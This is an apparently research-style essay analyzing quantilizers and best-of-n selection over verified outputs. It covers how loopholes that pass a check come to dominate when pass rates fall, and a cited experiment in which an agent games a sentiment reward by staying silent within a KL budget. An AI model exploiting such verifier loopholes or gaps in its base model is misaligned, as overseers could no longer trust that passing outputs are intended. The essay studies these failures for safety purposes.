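A 2021 LessWrong post argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with a bounded amount of output. The bound is about log₂(1/q) bits, or 10 bits for q = 0.001.

The argument in one direction starts with a numbered list of 1,000 samples from γ. On average, one of them is in the top 0.1%. A perfect optimizer that sees the list can name the best sample with a number from 1 to 1,000, which takes 10 bits. With a few more bits, the list can be long enough to almost always contain a sample from the top 0.1%, so this restricted optimizer does about as well as the quantilizer.

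The other direction assumes that γ generates strategies from random bits. Any strategy with an n-bit description then has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. If q is 2⁻ⁿ, the best of these strategies fills the top q fraction by itself, unless better strategies are already there. So the quantilizer does at least as well as a perfect optimizer that can only write n bits. The objector concludes that quantilization fails, because AI safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found that unsatisfactory.

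The equivalence holds to within a few bits, and best-of-1,000 is an example of it. It confirms that the protection comes from limiting selection, and it shows that a very small q barely limits it. With q = 2⁻⁵⁰ and a base distribution of random bits, the quantilizer can do whatever the best 50-bit program does.

But the conclusion doesn't follow for other base distributions, because the number of bits alone doesn't determine the risk. The bound b/q can also be written as

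b/q = 2^−(log₂(1/b) − log₂(1/q)).

The first term in the parentheses is the number of bits of selection needed to single out the unintended outputs from γ, and the second is the number the quantilizer applies. With b = 0.000001 and q = 0.001, these are about 20 and 10 bits, and the 10-bit difference gives the risk of 0.1%. Each additional bit of selection the quantilizer applies doubles the bound.

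Now suppose γ produces random bits, and 1 in 1,000 random programs returns the empty list. Singling out the loophole takes only 10 bits, and the same quantilizer gives no protection against it. Both quantilizers are equivalent to optimizers with the same amount of output, but the bound is 0.1% for the first and 100% for the second.

The output can still be useful under a limit of 10 bits. Those bits only select a draft, which can be a program of several thousand lines. Nearly all of the information in the draft comes from γ, including whatever γ has learned about what programmers usually want.

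The bound would hold even if the optimizer were searching for a loophole, since it could only return one already among the finished drafts. This requires that the optimizer has no influence over how the generator writes the drafts.

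## When quantilizing over verified outputs gives little protection

Quantilizing over the fastest fraction r of the passing outputs limits the unintended share to (b/p)/r. This bound is small only when unintended outputs are rare among those that pass, which they may not be if p is very low or b is high.

### Low pass rates

A developer seldom knows b but may be able to put an upper limit on it. Let h be the total probability under γ of harmful drafts, meaning those that exploit a loophole or try to. Some of these drafts fail the check, so b is at most h, and the unintended share is at most h/p. Once p falls to h, this bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the share.

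Pass rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. If a proof has 100 steps and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.9, the pass rate p is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. The bound is then about 37,600 times worse than on a task the generator always passes.

The actual risk grows that much only if the loophole is easier than the proof. A loophole that also took 100 steps would become rarer at the same rate as the proof, so its share would not change. But loopholes tend to be short. Suppose one draft in a million attempts a five-step loophole and the rest attempt the intended proof, with the same 0.9 chance of success per step.

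| Steps in the intended proof | Pass rate | Bound h/p | Actual unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 0.0008% | 0.0005% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 150 | 0.00007% | none | 81% |
| 200 | 0.00006% | none | 99.9% |

The generator attempts the loophole equally often in every row. Only the success rate of its attempts at the intended solution changes, and at about 136 steps that rate is no higher than the loophole's.

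Checking each step separately can avoid this. If the generator redraws a wrong step until it is right, a 100-step proof takes about 111 step attempts on average, and nearly every draft passes. The unintended share is then one in a million, the rate at which the generator uses the loophole. This works only if the tool can detect a wrong step immediately. A proof assistant rejects an invalid step at once, but it can't detect that a valid step doesn't help complete the proof.

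### When most passing outputs are unintended

On a hard task like those described earlier (a = 0.000001 and b = 0.0001), a quantilizer that samples from the passing outputs returns an unintended one 99% of the time. This happens even when the quantilizer works correctly, because most passing outputs exploit a loophole. Sampling only from the fastest passing outputs raises that percentage if the loophole outputs are faster than the intended solutions. A secondary objective could help only if it ranked the intended solutions first, and even then the developer would need to set r to about 1% or less.

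One could instead penalize outputs that look unlike the generator's ordinary drafts, counting failed drafts as well as verified ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes such a penalty for best-of-n with a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts how good an answer is. The method subtracts a small amount from the scores of typical answers and a large amount from those of atypical ones. On a verified programming task, a one-line program would look atypical if the other drafts ran to 200 lines. But a correct program that the generator writes once in a million drafts may also look atypical, so the penalty could reject both.

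### A base distribution that already favors the loophole

The bound also gives little protection if γ itself often produces loopholes. Suppose a = 0.1, and training on the check has raised b from 0.000001 to 0.01, as could happen with a trick like the `result := 0` program in Tan's training run. If the developer uses the trained model as γ, the unintended share rises from 0.001% to about 9%. If the loopholes are also the fastest programs, they fill the top 9%, and quantilizing with any smaller r returns only loopholes.

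The developer can keep the untrained model as γ, though it may pass too rarely to be practical. The developer can also draw from the trained model, whose distribution is π, and correct for the training by accepting each passing draft x with a probability proportional to γ(x)/π(x). This requires computing the probability of a given output under both models. In the example, if training did not change the intended solutions' probabilities, the developer would accept all of them but only one loophole in 10,000. Loopholes would again make up 0.001% of the accepted drafts, and the developer would discard only about 9% of the passing drafts.

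Training usually changes more than that. If training has made some intended solutions much rarer, the correction has to discard most drafts to compensate. For a model that reasons before answering, the probability of a program is also hard to calculate, because many chains of reasoning can lead to it.

Human drafts can have the same problem. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* pointed out that all the teachers providing demonstrations might exploit the metric as far as they can. This could happen if the teachers are programmers who have spent years getting code past a particular verifier.

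### Imitating a trusted programmer

Even if the programmers are trustworthy and never write loopholes, the developer can't sample from them a million times, so γ will be a model that imitates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that an optimizer can exploit the difference between such a model and the people it imitates. The paper studied limits on KL divergence rather than quantilizers, but both methods rely on the base distribution.

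A model can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person being imitated. For example, a programmer might never take a loophole, while an imitator takes it with probability one in a million because its data can't rule it out. A second model that behaves exactly like the imitator then has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the programmer.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives simpler ones more weight. For any hypothesis, the proof constructs a second one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the reward. Both fit past data equally well. If the switch adds Δ bits to the description, the second hypothesis gets at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An optimizer can therefore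 wait for an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, then pursue the reward almost without restriction while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small. More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an older language model, as the base distribution. An agent played a teacher and received a reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and the agent received that score repeatedly. Switching to silence used much of the budget, but staying silent used little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 88.7%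 of the time.

A quantilizer would limit this behavior better. With 10 nats, an optimizer can *always* do something that the imitator does once in about 22,000 conversations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in about 220 conversations. But its bound still uses the imitator's b, even if the programmer's own b is zero.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true demonstrator is in the set, no action gets more probability than the demonstrator would give it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. They think an ensemble of models might be a start, but are reluctant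 to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Refusing tasks with low pass rates

A developer can also decline to answer. Under a simple stopping rule, the developer estimates the pass rate on each task and refuses the task if the estimate is below a threshold p₀. If the estimates are right, the unintended share on every accepted task is at most

h/p ≤ h/p₀.

For a quantilizer that picks from the fastest fraction r, the limit is h/(r·p₀). The table shows the p₀ required when h is one in a million.

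| Largest acceptable unintended share | p₀ without ranking by speed | p₀ when choosing from the fastest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 |

In the last cell, the developer can accept only tasks on which every draft passes.

The harm done by errors suggests where to set the threshold p₀. If an intended solution is worth 1 and an unintended output is worth −L, returning a passing output is worthwhile only when the unintended share is below 1/(1 + L). Setting p₀ = (1 + L)h guarantees that the share does not exceed this limit. With h = 0.000001 and L = 999, p₀ is 0.001. Stroebl and colleagues found that when false passes do enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero, which amounts to refusing the task.

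How many tasks the rule abandons depends on how their difficulty varies. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama 3 model almost never solved 44 of 128 mathematics problems, so a strict rule could abandon about a third of the set. This could happen even though the model's average solve rate was 27%, well above every threshold in the table except the last. Developers are also most likely to want a stronger search for the problems the model almost never solves.

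Estimating p also takes draws. On a task with a pass rate of 0.001, 1,000 drafts contain no passing output 37% of the time. The developer can avoid estimating p by returning the first passing draft and giving up after R = 1/p₀ draws. The chance of returning an unintended output is then at most R·b, which is no more than h/p₀.

The number is the same, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits the risk of a loophole per task attempted, not the share of loopholes among returned outputs. On the hard task above, a search limited to 1,000 draws would return an output only about 10% of the time, but that output would almost always be a loophole. The developer gets fewer loopholes in total but still shouldn't trust an output returned for that task.

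*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses a similar limit. Its algorithm draws from several models, some of which may be unsafe, and returns nothing if it accepts no candidate within R rounds. A smaller R gives safer outputs but more refusals. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), presents a version that excludes models it identifies as unsafe and always eventually returns an output. This is a disadvantage when searching against a weak specification, because if the search can't reach an intended solution, the only passing output it can return is a loophole.

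### Estimating the harmful probability

The stopping rule requires an upper limit on h, which is harder to get than a pass rate. If a reviewer reads n random drafts and finds none harmful, the 95% upper limit on h is about 3/n. Showing that h is below one in a million would require reading 3 million drafts, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each.

Reading only passing outputs takes much less time. Reviewing 3,000 of them takes 250 hours, and finding no unintended solutions supports an estimate that their share is below 0.1%. But if the outputs are all for one task, the reviewer already has a program they know is good and no longer needs the quantilizer, so the estimate is useful only if it carries over to tasks that nobody has reviewed.

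Iyengar's method, SPLIT, is designed to make that transfer. It uses a labeled sample from some tasks, typically 8 to 64 drafts per task, to estimate how difficulty and verifier errors vary, then uses those estimates to choose models and sample sizes for new tasks. Its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible success rate. That margin is small enough for allocating a budget, but it is eight times as large as a risk of 0.1%.

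Estimates also don't transfer safely from one generator to another. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests. This is compatible with the earlier finding that weaker models have a higher unintended share. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 1% of its wrong programs pass, so that b = 0.008 and the share is 3.8%. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, b is 0.005 and the share is only 0.6%. A developer who assumed the 1% still applied would put the strong model's b at 0.001, a fifth of its true value.

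### Repeated use

A small risk per task adds up. If each returned output is unintended with probability u, and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one unintended output in m uses is

1 − (1 − u)ᵐ.

With u = 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% after 100 uses and 63% after 1,000. To keep it near 1% over 1,000 uses, u must be about 0.001%, which requires p₀ = 0.1 when h is one in a million. Keeping it near 1% over 100,000 uses would require u to be a tenth of h, which no threshold can achieve because h/p₀ is never smaller than h.

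The outputs may not be independent, since the same loophole may work on every task that shares a specification. The average number of failures is still mu, but a developer may see none for a long time and then many at once. A developer who notices the first failure can repair the specification and prevent the rest.

Running the quantilizer again because the first program was too slow also adds risk. If a developer runs it ten times with r = 0.01 and keeps the fastest result, the bound on the chance of an unintended program is ten times higher. In the earlier example, where one passing draft in 100,000 is unintended, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%.

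### Experiments with imperfect scores

The quantilizer's guarantee holds even if hidden harm is unlimited, but it assumes that hidden benefits are limited. Carey found that in the reverse case, where only the harm is limited, either plain optimization or plain imitation has a better guarantee. Verified programs usually fit the quantilizer's assumption, since a loophole can do great harm and programs seldom have large unspecified benefits. A program that runs in isolation, where a failure does little harm, may fit the reverse case. The developer might then do better to keep the fastest verified program.

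The results on the three simulated tasks in Carey's experiments didn't match the theory closely. Only the pinball task met the conditions for the quantilizer's guarantee, yet the quantilizers did best on the hopping task. Small samples may be part of the reason. Carey had 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1% was about four games.

Newer work studies best-of-n with learned reward models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured how far its average true reward falls short of that of a good comparison policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most a constant times

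C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

where N is the number of drafts and ε² is the reward model's average squared error under γ. C measures how much the comparison policy has to favor outputs that γ rarely produces. Drawing more drafts reduces the first term, since good outputs become more likely to appear, but increases the second, since outputs with inflated scores do too. Huang and colleagues prove that the second kind of loss really occurs in the worst case.

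We can illustrate this result with a formal check that scores each passing output 1, where the true reward is 1 only for intended solutions. The squared error ε² is then b. If the comparison policy samples from γ's intended solutions, C is 1/a. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C·ε²), which is √(b/a) here. A better selection method therefore can't make up for a low ratio of intended to unintended outputs.

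The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm weights each draft by how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and limits how much the probability of any output can grow. Its developers compared it with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and science questions. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to a single draft, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. Many of the differences between the methods weren't statistically significant.

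Softer selection has helped in other settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the true reward under best-of-n eventually falls as n grows, and that choosing randomly among high-scoring answers can reach the peak without the later decline. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the same idea on robots with 75 candidate actions. The better settings raised safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8%, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

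None of these experiments used a formal check. Carey used game and control scores, Cohen and colleagues used a sentiment score, and the best-of-n studies used learned or predicted scores. Iyengar's verifiers include unit tests and language-model judges. Huang and colleagues mention a proof checker only as a possible *true* reward, and Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles that never accept a wrong answer. Both treatments are reasonable when the theorem matches what its author meant, but neither covers weak specifications.

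The benefits also don't carry over directly to a pass/fail check. Softer selection helps by reducing the advantage of the highest scores, but all passing outputs have the same score. InferenceTimePessimism would therefore leave the unintended share at b/p, just as the KL penalty does.
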